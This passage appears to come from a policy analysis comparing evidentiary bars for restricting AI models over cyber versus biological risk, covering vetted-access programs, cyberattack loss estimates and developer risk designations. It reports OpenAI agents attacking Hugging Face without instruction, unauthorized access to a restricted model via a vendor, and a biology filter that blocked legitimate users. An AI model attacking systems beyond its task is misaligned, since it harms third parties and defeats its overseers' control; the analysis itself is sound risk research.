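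*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) urges governments to encourage schemes that would keep models available to allied countries' cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even when general access stops. No such scheme protected foreign users of Fable 5 in June. Developers can't fix this with more careful vetting, because the order applied to all foreign nationals.

### Stolen accounts and other leaks

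An attacker who can't pass the checks may try to take over the account of someone who has. Admitting more defenders also creates more accounts to steal. If 1,000 organizations each gave access to 75 people, and attackers took over one account in 10,000 each year, that would be seven or eight accounts a year.

Many of these programs' conditions address this risk. Anthropic's Defense Access allows API keys, the long passwords that software uses to reach a model, only if they expire within seven days. From 15 December it allows none, and users must sign in with credentials that a fake login page can't capture. The higher tiers add background checks, which address the risk from dishonest employees as well as thieves. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses that the customer has registered.

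The developer also monitors how a stolen account is used and can shut it down. That makes the account less useful than a copy of the model, although a single working exploit could make the theft worthwhile. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

The best-known leak bypassed customer vetting. On the day Anthropic announced its limited release of Mythos Preview, members of a private online forum got into the model, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Arab News in *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from earlier leaks about the company's practices. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed only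 that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. Checking customers' identities would not have prevented this, so a developer's suppliers need at least as much scrutiny as its customers.

### Who chooses, and how fast

In June, Axios described Anthropic and OpenAI as a new center of power in cybersecurity (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, but now a firm can fall behind its rivals if an AI developer refuses it access. The two companies also sell security products, so they sometimes decide whether competitors get access.

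IAPS adds that developers design their programs without seeing the government's classified intelligence on threats. A government might therefore make better choices about some defenders. But putting officials in charge would have its own risks, as companies found when they lost access to Mythos 5 in June. Published criteria and an independent appeal would limit the power of whoever decides.

Anthropic's criteria are more specific than OpenAI's. Its help page lists evidence that a testing firm can offer, such as a recent credit for a published vulnerability, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days. OpenAI lists broad factors, including an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a support reply told a user who had passed the identity check but still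 been turned down that the program allowed no retries or appeals, which would have left an honest applicant rejected by mistake with no remedy.

Fast approval matters most during an attack. Suppose ransomware hits a hospital on a Friday night and the hospital applies for Defense Access at once. If Anthropic meets its two-day target, approval arrives on Sunday night, and on most business products an administrator must then turn on access for the right people. Hugging Face analyzed its intruder's log with AI in hours. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, and Anthropic says it is missing that target because of high demand.

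The seat limits could also cause trouble in a crisis. If an organization that uses Red Team Access through Anthropic's developer console goes over 75 users, all its workspaces lose access until the number falls, so a manager who hurriedly adds a 76th person would cut off everyone.

An article in War on the Rocks proposes emergency access for defenders at federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors after a major incident. An intruder could pose as a victim, so fast access is safest when someone who already knows the victim, such as a national cyber agency, confirms the emergency. A hospital can also hire approved responders. A firm in Anthropic's program may use Claude on a customer's systems once Anthropic has separately approved that service, and the customer receives only the finished work. Both options depend on arrangements made before the attack, which small organizations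 are least likely to have.

### What graded access saves when a designation is mistaken

Suppose a developer wrongly designates a model that would have saved 10,000 security teams $10,000 each. Withholding the model from everyone costs defenders $100 million. If the developer instead gives access to 2,000 of the teams, and paperwork and remaining refusals reduce their savings by a tenth, those teams save $18 million and the mistake still costs defenders $82 million.

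The result improves if the developer picks its teams well. A few organizations maintain software that millions of others use, and their fixes protect people who never applied. If the 2,000 teams accounted for 70% of the total savings, the program would recover $63 million, and the mistake would cost $37 million. This is a reason to admit maintainers of shared software first, as Glasswing did. Admitting them does not help protect code that exists at only one company, because nobody else will search it.

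The recovery also depends on how much the program unlocks, and it is zero for a Blue user of GPT-6.2 Astra without Red approval. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic's October change did more for individuals because it let them use the company's strongest models for ordinary defensive work.

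Graded access could also make a mistaken designation last longer. The companies best able to challenge a restriction are usually the first to receive an exemption, and then have little reason to complain on behalf of those without one. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that managed access also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims about its model, so they are less likely to catch the mistake.

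Developers could use records from their vetted-access programs to check whether a restriction is still useful. They could take a random sample of the tasks that vetted users completed with the restricted model, run them again on the best open-weight model, and publish how many that model also completed. If it completed nearly all of them, including the exploits, the restriction would provide little protection, and developers could lift it for everyone.

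## Is the damage from cyberattacks bounded and repairable?

Giving defenders a strong model is easier to justify if attackers who get hold of it can do only limited, repairable damage. Some researchers think this describes cyberattacks in general. They claim that the loss from any one attack has a limit, that victims can get their systems back, and that a flaw stays fixed once somebody has repaired it. Each claim can be true without the others. For example, a hospital might restore every server within a week, although patients died during the outage and the hospital next door still has the same flaw.

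### What the largest events cost

Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, have half a century of records on the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes. Cyberattacks have no equivalent record, so Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, collected 93 published estimates for 24 events between 1998 and 2024, each of which had many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The estimates he found most credible, one per event, add up to about $356 billion, although his summary by category comes to about $378 billion.

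The table shows four of his events and two others. In 2021 ransomware shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast. According to Small Wars Journal, the pipeline was running again in five days, and the full economic loss was not much higher than the insured loss. In September 2025 an attack halted production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Computer Weekly reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the carmaker and more than 5,000 other organizations.

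| Event | Estimated loss | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | $4 billion | Another estimate is $8 billion |
| NotPetya malware, 2017 | $10 billion | $3 billion to $57 billion |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | About $10 million insured | Leaves out uninsured losses |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $1.6 billion | A forecast from April 2024, not a final cost |
| Faulty CrowdStrike update, 2024 | $1.7 billion | $1 billion to $5.4 billion |
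| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion | £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion |

*Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025) puts the £1.9 billion cost of the attack on Jaguar Land Rover at about $2.5 billion. That is roughly 500 times the average cost of a data breach, which is $4.99 million according to IBM (2026), a seller of security services.

Even the best-known damage estimates are rough. NotPetya spread from Ukrainian tax software to at least 65 countries, and the $10 billion estimate of its damage comes from the White House. Johansmeyer discards RAND's range of $3 billion to $57 billion as too wide to use, which leaves estimates between $8 billion and $10 billion. The $8 billion estimate comes from an offhand remark he made at an insurance workshop. The Change Healthcare figure covers only the losses expected by the company's owner, UnitedHealth, and excludes those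 of the hospitals and pharmacies that relied on the company's payment systems.

CrowdStrike's faulty update was not an attack, but it shows what can happen when one product fails on many machines at once. Two analytics firms gave estimates of the damage that were far apart. Johansmeyer preferred the lower one because the higher one, $5.4 billion, didn't fit what insurers expected to pay.

### Does the record set a limit?

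Johansmeyer finds his list of cyber catastrophes reassuring. The costliest were SoBig and MyDoom, email worms from 2003 and 2004 that cost about $73 billion each in 2025 dollars. Events from 1998 to 2004 account for 82% of the total cost, and no event since 2009 has reached the average of $14.8 billion. Cyber catastrophes cost a little over $130 billion in 2003, their worst year, while natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024.

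The decline in costs is weaker evidence than it looks because the early figures are the least reliable. Many come from popular articles that copy one another, and Johansmeyer relies heavily on Mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear. If Mi2g's figures are too high, cyberattacks were never as costly as the list suggests, but their cost hasn't fallen much either.

A list of past events can't establish the maximum cost of a future one. If future events come from the same distribution as the 24 on the list, the chance that the next one will be the costliest so far is 1 in 25, and the chance that at least one of the next ten will break the record is 10 in 34, or about 29%. These chances are too high if attacks are getting less costly, and too low if AI lets attackers do new kinds of damage. The calculation doesn't estimate how much costlier a record-breaking event would be.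 None of the 24 events destroyed part of a power grid, poisoned a water supply or stopped a country's payments, so the list is a poor guide to what such an attack would cost.

A limit on the damage from any single cyberattack wouldn't limit the total damage either. If each of the 22,000 or so breaches in Verizon's latest annual report cost only a tenth of IBM's average breach cost, together they would cost $11 billion. That is close to the combined losses from the 24 events on Johansmeyer's list, which average $13 billion a year. AI that helps criminals attack more clinics and small firms could double the total cost of ordinary breaches without causing any event large enough for his list.

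### Insurers' worst cases

Insurance researchers also model attacks that haven't happened. In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Eling describes six scenarios for the United States that he and two colleagues compared using one method from disaster economics. For each scenario, they assumed how much of a sector's output would stop and how quickly it would recover, then modeled how the loss would spread to other sectors that depend on it. The $8 billion estimate for WannaCry also comes from Eling, who takes it from a business journal.

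The largest loss in the six scenarios is $62.1 billion, or 0.3% of American GDP, from an attack on hospitals that takes two to three weeks to repair. With more favorable assumptions about recovery, the same attack costs $6.2 billion. A coordinated attack on several sectors costs between $24.2 billion and $47.1 billion. The estimated cost of a major cloud provider failing is $0.54 billion to $1.26 billion, because Eling expects a relatively quick recovery.

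Real failures suggest that the cloud estimate is low. CrowdStrike's update cost at least $1 billion and perhaps several times that. On 13 November 2026 a fault in air traffic control communications stopped departures across the United States for less than five hours, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026). Airlines canceled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy put the cost in the billions. Both events show that a short technical fault can be expensive, though neither was a cloud failure and Duffy's figure is rough.

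Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, estimated far larger losses from an attack on a major payments system, which it modeled with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. If the attack happened, the world would lose an estimated $3.5 trillion in output over five years. That figure is a probability-weighted average of three scenarios, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Lloyd's gives the mildest scenario a 3.32% chance, the middle one 0.50% and the most extreme 0.12%, or about 4% in total, so the expected loss is about $140 billion.

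Lloyd's describes these as chances over the next five years, but it also calls the mildest attack a one-in-30-year event, which would match a 3.3% chance every year. If the percentages are annual, the chance of such an attack within five years is about 18%, and the expected loss is several times higher.

Johansmeyer's *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (2024) objects that the scenario "strains credulity" because its loss is more than ten times that of all the cyber catastrophes he had then counted combined. This is a good reason not to treat $3.5 trillion as a forecast, but it doesn't make the loss impossible. Both he and Lloyd's have a stake in the question. He works in reinsurance and argues that insurers can absorb cyber losses, and more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums go through Lloyd's.

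The American share of the loss Lloyd's estimates is $1.1 trillion, nearly 18 times Eling's worst case. Much of the gap probably comes from assumptions about time. Eling assumes hospitals are running again within three weeks, whereas Lloyd's counts lost output over five years. Lloyd's doesn't say in its announcement how long payments would be down, so readers can't judge whether the size of the loss comes from the attack or from a long economic slump afterwards.

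### Getting systems back

Johansmeyer thinks cyber losses have a limit because people can reverse the damage quickly. In 2015, an attack on Ukraine's power grid left 230,000 people without electricity for up to six hours. Hurricane Ida, by comparison, left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week. Crews had to replace more than 22,000 power poles and 5,261 transformers that the storm destroyed, whereas staff can often reinstall damaged software from a copy.

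Defenders can also disconnect infected machines before malware spreads further, and many keep backups. Ransomware gangs have a reason to leave victims able to recover, because few people would pay for files that nobody can restore. *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that governments able to cause a catastrophe hold back because they fear the United States would identify them and retaliate.

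These incentives don't restrain every attacker. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid couldn't get their files back, and the American government blamed Russia's military for the attack. OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face in July, weren't looking for money and had no country to protect from retaliation.

An attack also takes longer to repair than an accident of similar size, because staff must make sure the intruder is gone before they trust a restored system. On 12 November 2026 a software defect and a surge in traffic disabled more than 80% of the servers in one Microsoft 365 gateway, and the outage lasted nearly a day. That month Vanderbilt University switched off several Microsoft services after a cyber incident and warned that restoring access could take several weeks, according to IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November*. Jaguar Land Rover's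 factories were shut for five weeks from 1 September 2025, and analysts didn't expect a full recovery until January 2026, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025).

Recovery could take much longer if AI agents attacked many organizations at once. Suppose a country has 100 teams that can each rebuild a hospital's network in three weeks. If attackers hit 20 hospitals, all of them are back after three weeks. If agents hit 500 on the same day, the teams need five rounds, so the last hospitals are back after 15 weeks and the average hospital is down for nine. The larger attack hits 25 times as many hospitals but causes 75 times as much downtime. AI could also speed up the repairs, as it sped up Hugging Face's investigation, but small hospitals may not have it ready.

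### Harm that remains after the repair

Restoring a hospital's systems after a cyberattack does not undo the harm to its patients. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. According to their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), patient numbers fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in the hospital when an attack began, deaths in the hospital rose by 34% to 38%.

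SecureWorld (2024) reports that when an attack takes down a hospital's systems, deaths among Medicare patients already admitted rise from about three per 100 to about four. Counting only these patients makes the result more convincing, because the attack can't have changed which patients came in. But it leaves out people whose ambulances had to drive to a hospital farther away, so it may miss some of the deaths.

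CSIS's claim that "no one has ever died from a cyberattack" is therefore hard to defend. The claim may have lasted so long because nobody can identify the two patients who would otherwise have lived.

Data theft also can't be undone. Good backups let a victim restore its files without paying a ransom, but they don't stop a gang from publishing patients' records. People can replace a bank card after a theft, but not a date of birth or a medical history. In November an attacker used a flaw in Optimizely, a service for testing website designs, to insert malicious code into the projects of 178 organizations, including sites associated with the BBC and CNN. IBTimes UK reports that the company fixed the flaw and removed the code. Investigators traced only about $7,040 in stolen cryptocurrency, but the number of payment cards exposed is unknown.

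Physical damage would remove the advantage that Johansmeyer sees in cyberattacks. If an intruder made a power company's transformers destroy themselves, crews would have to replace them, as they did after Hurricane Ida. An intruder who changed the chemical doses at a water plant could make people ill before operators noticed, and resetting the controls wouldn't cure them. Such attacks have been rare, but Stuxnet showed they are possible. A capable model might make it easier to learn how a plant works, though how much easier is uncertain.

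### Does a flaw stay fixed?

Johansmeyer cites the scholar Max Smeets, who calls cyber weapons "short-lived" and contrasts them with Kalashnikov rifles from the early 1950s that can still kill. An exploit loses its value when the last worthwhile target installs the fix. Optimizely's customers got the fix quickly because the company runs the software on its own servers and could repair it for everyone.

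When owners have to install the fix themselves, an exploit can stay useful for years. WannaCry, one of the costliest attacks of the past decade, used a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, and equipment like the abandoned refrigeration controllers will never get a fix. Engineers also keep adding new flaws, such as the defect behind Microsoft's November outage, which first appeared in July.

A flaw can be fixed for good in a particular line of code, but much less reliably across all the machines that run it. When thousands of organizations share a program, one flaw can expose all of them until they update.

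### Compared with a pathogen

A contagious pathogen can infect people whether or not they use computers, and nobody can disconnect a population the way a company disconnects its servers. Engineers can copy a finished software patch to a million machines at almost no cost. A vaccine takes much longer than a patch to develop and test, factories have to make every dose, and the pathogen may mutate in the meantime. Pathogens also kill directly, whereas most cyberattacks can kill only by interrupting something that people depend on, so staff may be able to prevent deaths by, for example, keeping paper records or operating a valve by hand.

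Using the same partner and measure as for the payments attack, Lloyd's (2024) estimated that a pandemic would cost the world $13.6 trillion over five years, with a range of $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion. The central estimate is nearly four times the loss from the payments attack. The pandemic's expected loss, which takes probability into account, is $396 billion, about 2.8 times that of the payments attack. The ranges overlap, since the most extreme cyberattack would cost more than twice as much as the mildest pandemic. But these figures count only lost economic output, not deaths, which are a pandemic's worst effect.

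The contrast is weaker for pathogens that don't spread easily from person to person. Anthrax, for example, mainly harms the people exposed to the release, so an attack with it could do less damage than a long blackout across several states. In a 2015 scenario that Johansmeyer cites, Lloyd's put the cost of a cyberattack that blacked out the northeastern United States at between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion.

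Malware can also spread faster than any disease. WannaCry reached about 150 countries and, according to Eling, forced whole organizations offline within hours, before most could prepare. And "cannot be patched" describes some machines better than people, because many people who survive an infection become immune for a time, while an abandoned controller keeps its vulnerabilities after its manufacturer stops issuing fixes.

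## Should restricting a model over cyber risk require stronger evidence than over biological risk?

Misjudging a model that can help someone make a pathogen could do far more harm than misjudging one that can help write malware, so developers have a reason to restrict the biological model on weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how well anyone can test for the danger.

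### A break-even probability

Let C be the harm from restricting a harmless model, L the harm from releasing a dangerous one, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. The expected harm is (1 − p) × C if the model is restricted and p × L if it is released, so restricting is the better choice when p is greater than C/(C + L). That threshold is about 9% if L is ten times C, and about 0.1% if L is 1,000 times C. Both ratios are illustrations, since nobody has measured C or L well enough to calculate a real threshold for cyber or biological risk.

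The break-even probability also determines who has the burden of proof. Suppose that before any tests, experts think a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the break-even probability is 0.1%, the developer should restrict the model unless tests lower the odds of danger about tenfold. If the break-even probability is 9%, the developer should release the model unless tests raise the odds about tenfold.

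Quick repairs and other limits on the harm lower L. If they cut L from 1,000 times C to ten times C, the break-even point would rise from 0.1% to 9%. A model's value to defenders raises C, and doubling C from there would raise the break-even point to about 17%. Halving L instead would have the same effect. This could happen if half of the attackers could get past the safeguards, because L counts only the harm that a restriction would prevent.

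Existing attack tools lower p, because a model is dangerous in this sense only if it adds to what attackers can already do. Suppose a developer is 60% sure that its model can write exploits for well-protected software, but sees a 20% chance that attackers couldn't get the same help elsewhere. Then p is 12%. If open-weight models improve over the next six months and that chance falls to 5%, p falls to 3%. With a break-even point of 9%, the developer would be right to restrict the model at first but wrong to keep restricting it.

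### Direct tests and proxies

Developers can have a model attack real software on their own machines and see whether the attack works. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra before designating it Critical. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that had become public more recently. While working on those flaws, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an attack.

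In expert-led assessments, Astra also built an attack on a hardened browser. Once the browser opened a web page, the attack ran commands on the computer outside the sandbox. On a hardened operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

Outsiders can check some results of this kind. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers used the specialized model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox. Mozilla rated them high severity and has begun releasing fixes. OpenAI also claims to have working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. It has sent 304 critical findings to the maintainers, who can run the code to check them.

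Developers can't test a model's biological risk by having it help make a dangerous pathogen, so they rely on proxies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tests of whether a model can supply useful information for each stage of making a biological weapon, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. A model that does well on these tests may still be of little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

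The largest attempt to measure that help directly is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet along with the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

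Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). People with AI did better at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%). They also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62 times.

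The trial was too small to settle the question. It was designed for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few participants succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also tested models from the summer of 2025. The participants were novices with four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of them never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

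The trial shows that proxies can mislead. The models did well on biology benchmarks, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with AI would finish. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But weak results for novices in 2025 can't show that the probability of danger from a 2026 model is below a threshold as low as 0.1%, especially if the user is a trained biologist.

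The evidence on uplift is better for biology, because the trial compared people with and without AI. OpenAI's account of the Astra tests mentions no such comparison. Tests on real software give much stronger evidence of what a model can do, but how much it helps a criminal who has other tools is still an inference.

### How the developers set the bar

OpenAI defines severe harm in every field as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It also requires that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, so a fast cyberattack can qualify even if its victims restore everything within a month.

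OpenAI associates very different harms with each level in biology and cybersecurity. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, which OpenAI thinks could cause millions of deaths. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI describes the harm as a larger volume of existing kinds of attack, which could upset the balance between offense and defense. In both fields, a High model needs misuse safeguards of the same standard before release.

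The table lists the main designations and restrictions with the evidence that the developers gave for them.

| Date | Model | Decision | Stated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Biology: stricter safeguards | Anthropic could not rule out uplift |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology: High | No definitive evidence |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber: High | No definitive evidence, but OpenAI could not rule it out |
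| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber: selected partners only | The model had found and exploited zero-days |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber: Critical | The model had built working attacks on hardened software |

OpenAI's two High designations rested on almost the same reasoning. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, the safety documentation for a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks by itself, OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would still have been "deeply irresponsible." NTI, a group that works on biosecurity, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that new technologies need.

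Seven months later, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High in cybersecurity either, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, found that the model was strong on narrow, well-defined tasks but completed none of the full attack scenarios in a test called CyScenarioBench.

OpenAI's precaution had limits, though, since it released at least two strong programming models without the High label. It judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max very capable in cybersecurity but below High, while expecting models to cross that threshold soon. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* gives the model's successor the same rating.

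OpenAI took precautions against Critical cyber capability before it had proof that a model had reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security controls. It compared this with its preparations for High biological capability in June 2025 and wrote that it was "applying the same principle". The tests that led to the Critical designation followed within 25 days. OpenAI has not designated any model Critical in biology. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, is Critical in cybersecurity but High in biology, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*.

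A Critical designation restricted OpenAI less in practice than its framework had suggested. In April 2025 the company promised to halt further development of any model designated Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused some training in August, but released Astra two days after the designation, after concluding that the safeguards were sufficient. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company was by then rewriting the framework.

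OpenAI's definitions also leave out much of the argument about existing tools. OpenAI counts a harm as new if nobody could cause it with the tools of about 2021 and without advanced AI. Its baseline therefore excludes an open-weight model released last month, whereas the baseline in Anthropic's jailbreak scale changes whenever a comparable tool becomes available. OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. But it must first confirm that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

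Anthropic has been more cautious about biology in some ways and about cybersecurity in others. It put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out biological uplift, according to a summary of the model's *System card*. But its tightest release restriction was over cyber risk. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of the model's cyber abilities, although its formal scaling policy did not require this, according to *Section 1* of a published summary of that model's system card.

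Anthropic restricted individual requests more strictly for biology than for cybersecurity. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, but allowed benign cybersecurity work and some low-risk dual-use work. Anthropic admits it knew the biology filter would block many legitimate users, but accepted this because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It writes that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

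The people affected included patients trying to understand a laboratory result, students, and doctors. Anthropic narrowed the filter on 7 August, about two months after the launch, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 therefore wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Some of that work necessarily looks dangerous. Makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

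Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets separate capability levels for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but takes a shared approach to preventing misuse in both. The company says it addresses risks in proportion to their severity (Google DeepMind (2025)), which would allow a different bar for each field. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF report* calls its estimates of harm from such weapons highly uncertain, for lack of historical and experimental data. In April 2026 the company added earlier warning levels that trigger a proportionate response before a model reaches the main threshold, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. These levels make the choice of bar less drastic, because a moderately worried developer can take moderate measures.

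### Reasons to demand more evidence in cybersecurity

The main reason to require stronger evidence for cyber risk is that the likely harm is less severe. The most expensive cyber events on record did less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI defines as severe harm, and victims could repair much of it. A pandemic could kill millions of people. If the cost of restriction, C, were the same in both fields, the break-even probability would be higher for cyber risk.

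Mistakenly restricting a model may not do the same amount of harm in cybersecurity as in biology, but nobody has published a comparison, so the claim that cyber restrictions do more harm needs evidence. A mistaken biology restriction can delay medicines, and Anthropic considers biology and medicine the field where AI could do the most good. Mistaken cyber restrictions are unusual, though, because they can add to the harm they are meant to prevent. If a hospital's model refuses to read an attack log, the hospital is more exposed to the intruder that same night, whereas delaying a vaccine project seldom makes an attack with a pathogen more likely or more damaging within days.

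Some of the cost falls on people outside security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, including long jobs by AI agents. In software that uses the model through OpenAI's API, a flagged task stops. An estimate of C that counted only security teams would therefore be too low.

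In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI argues that we are in a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. If so, a mistaken restriction now harms defenders more than it would if attackers were not about to gain those capabilities. OpenAI sells the models in question and benefits if governments accept this argument.

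Better tests also make it more practical to require strong evidence of cyber risk. A developer can run a model against real software and know within weeks whether it writes working exploits, so the requirement delays a decision only briefly. In biology, the same requirement could delay a decision for a long time, possibly indefinitely. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and their result is too uncertain to settle whether even the models they tested provide biological uplift.

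This argument supports a higher bar only for what the tests can measure. If a model fails to write exploits after a serious attempt, with good tools and a large budget, that is a fair reason to release it. If it succeeds, the developer still has to judge how much its help adds to that of other tools, and the evidence for that is about as indirect as in biology. Anthropic blocks searches only for flaws that other models can't easily find. This is a workable substitute for direct evidence, because anyone can run the same search on several models.

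### Reasons against a higher bar

AI cyber abilities have improved so fast that a developer who waits for proof before restricting a model could always be behind. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise that August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI reached its High level for cybersecurity risk in February 2026 and its Critical level in September.

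Outside tests support this. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks as 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. GPT-5.3-Codex completed no CyScenarioBench scenarios in February 2026. GPT-6 Astra later solved 8 of 11 scenarios at least once and GPT-6 Cyber solved all 11, according to Atom Heart Magazine. Irregular may have changed the test or the number of attempts in between, but the difference is large. A developer that left GPT-5.3-Codex unrestricted because of the February result might have been right about that model but badly prepared for the next ones.

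Fast progress also makes benchmarks less useful, because once a model scores 100%, the benchmark can't measure how much better the next model is. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was finding it harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached one of its thresholds, the ability to automate AI research, and that its assessments had become more subjective than it would like. A developer whose cyber benchmarks no longer distinguish between models has the same difficulty, so its evidence for releasing a model gets weaker as its models improve.

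These are good arguments for testing early and often, but weaker ones for restricting a model on limited evidence. This is because open-weight models also improve quickly, and each release makes a restriction less likely to keep an ability from attackers for long.

Correlated failure is a more direct objection to the claim that L is small in cybersecurity. Ordinary attacks hit one victim at a time, but an attack on a flaw in shared software can hit thousands at once. The average loss then depends heavily on rare disasters that may not appear in the historical record.

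As an invented example, suppose a missed danger usually costs $1 billion but costs $1 trillion one time in 100, for an average of about $11 billion. If a mistaken designation costs $1 billion, a developer that considered only the usual case would restrict the model when danger was more likely than not. Including the rare disaster lowers the break-even probability to about 8%. A history of repairable attacks is therefore not enough to set L.

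Correlated failure is also a problem in biology, and on a larger scale, so it narrows the gap between the two fields without closing it. It matters most for models that can find and exploit new flaws in software that many systems share. If a model only helps criminals write better phishing emails, losses are closer to independent, and the usual case is a better guide to the risk.

### Agents that nobody told to attack

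The arguments about existing tools assume that a human attacker decides to use the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, though their task had not asked them to. Criminals' existing access to good tools does not reduce this danger, because L and p here depend on the model's behavior and on how well its developer contains it.

OpenAI's rules reflect this difference. They require safeguards against a model's own misconduct before large-scale internal use if the model is rated High in cybersecurity, but not if it is rated High only in biology. A software agent needs only a network connection to do harm, whereas a biological model would need people or automated laboratory equipment to act for it.

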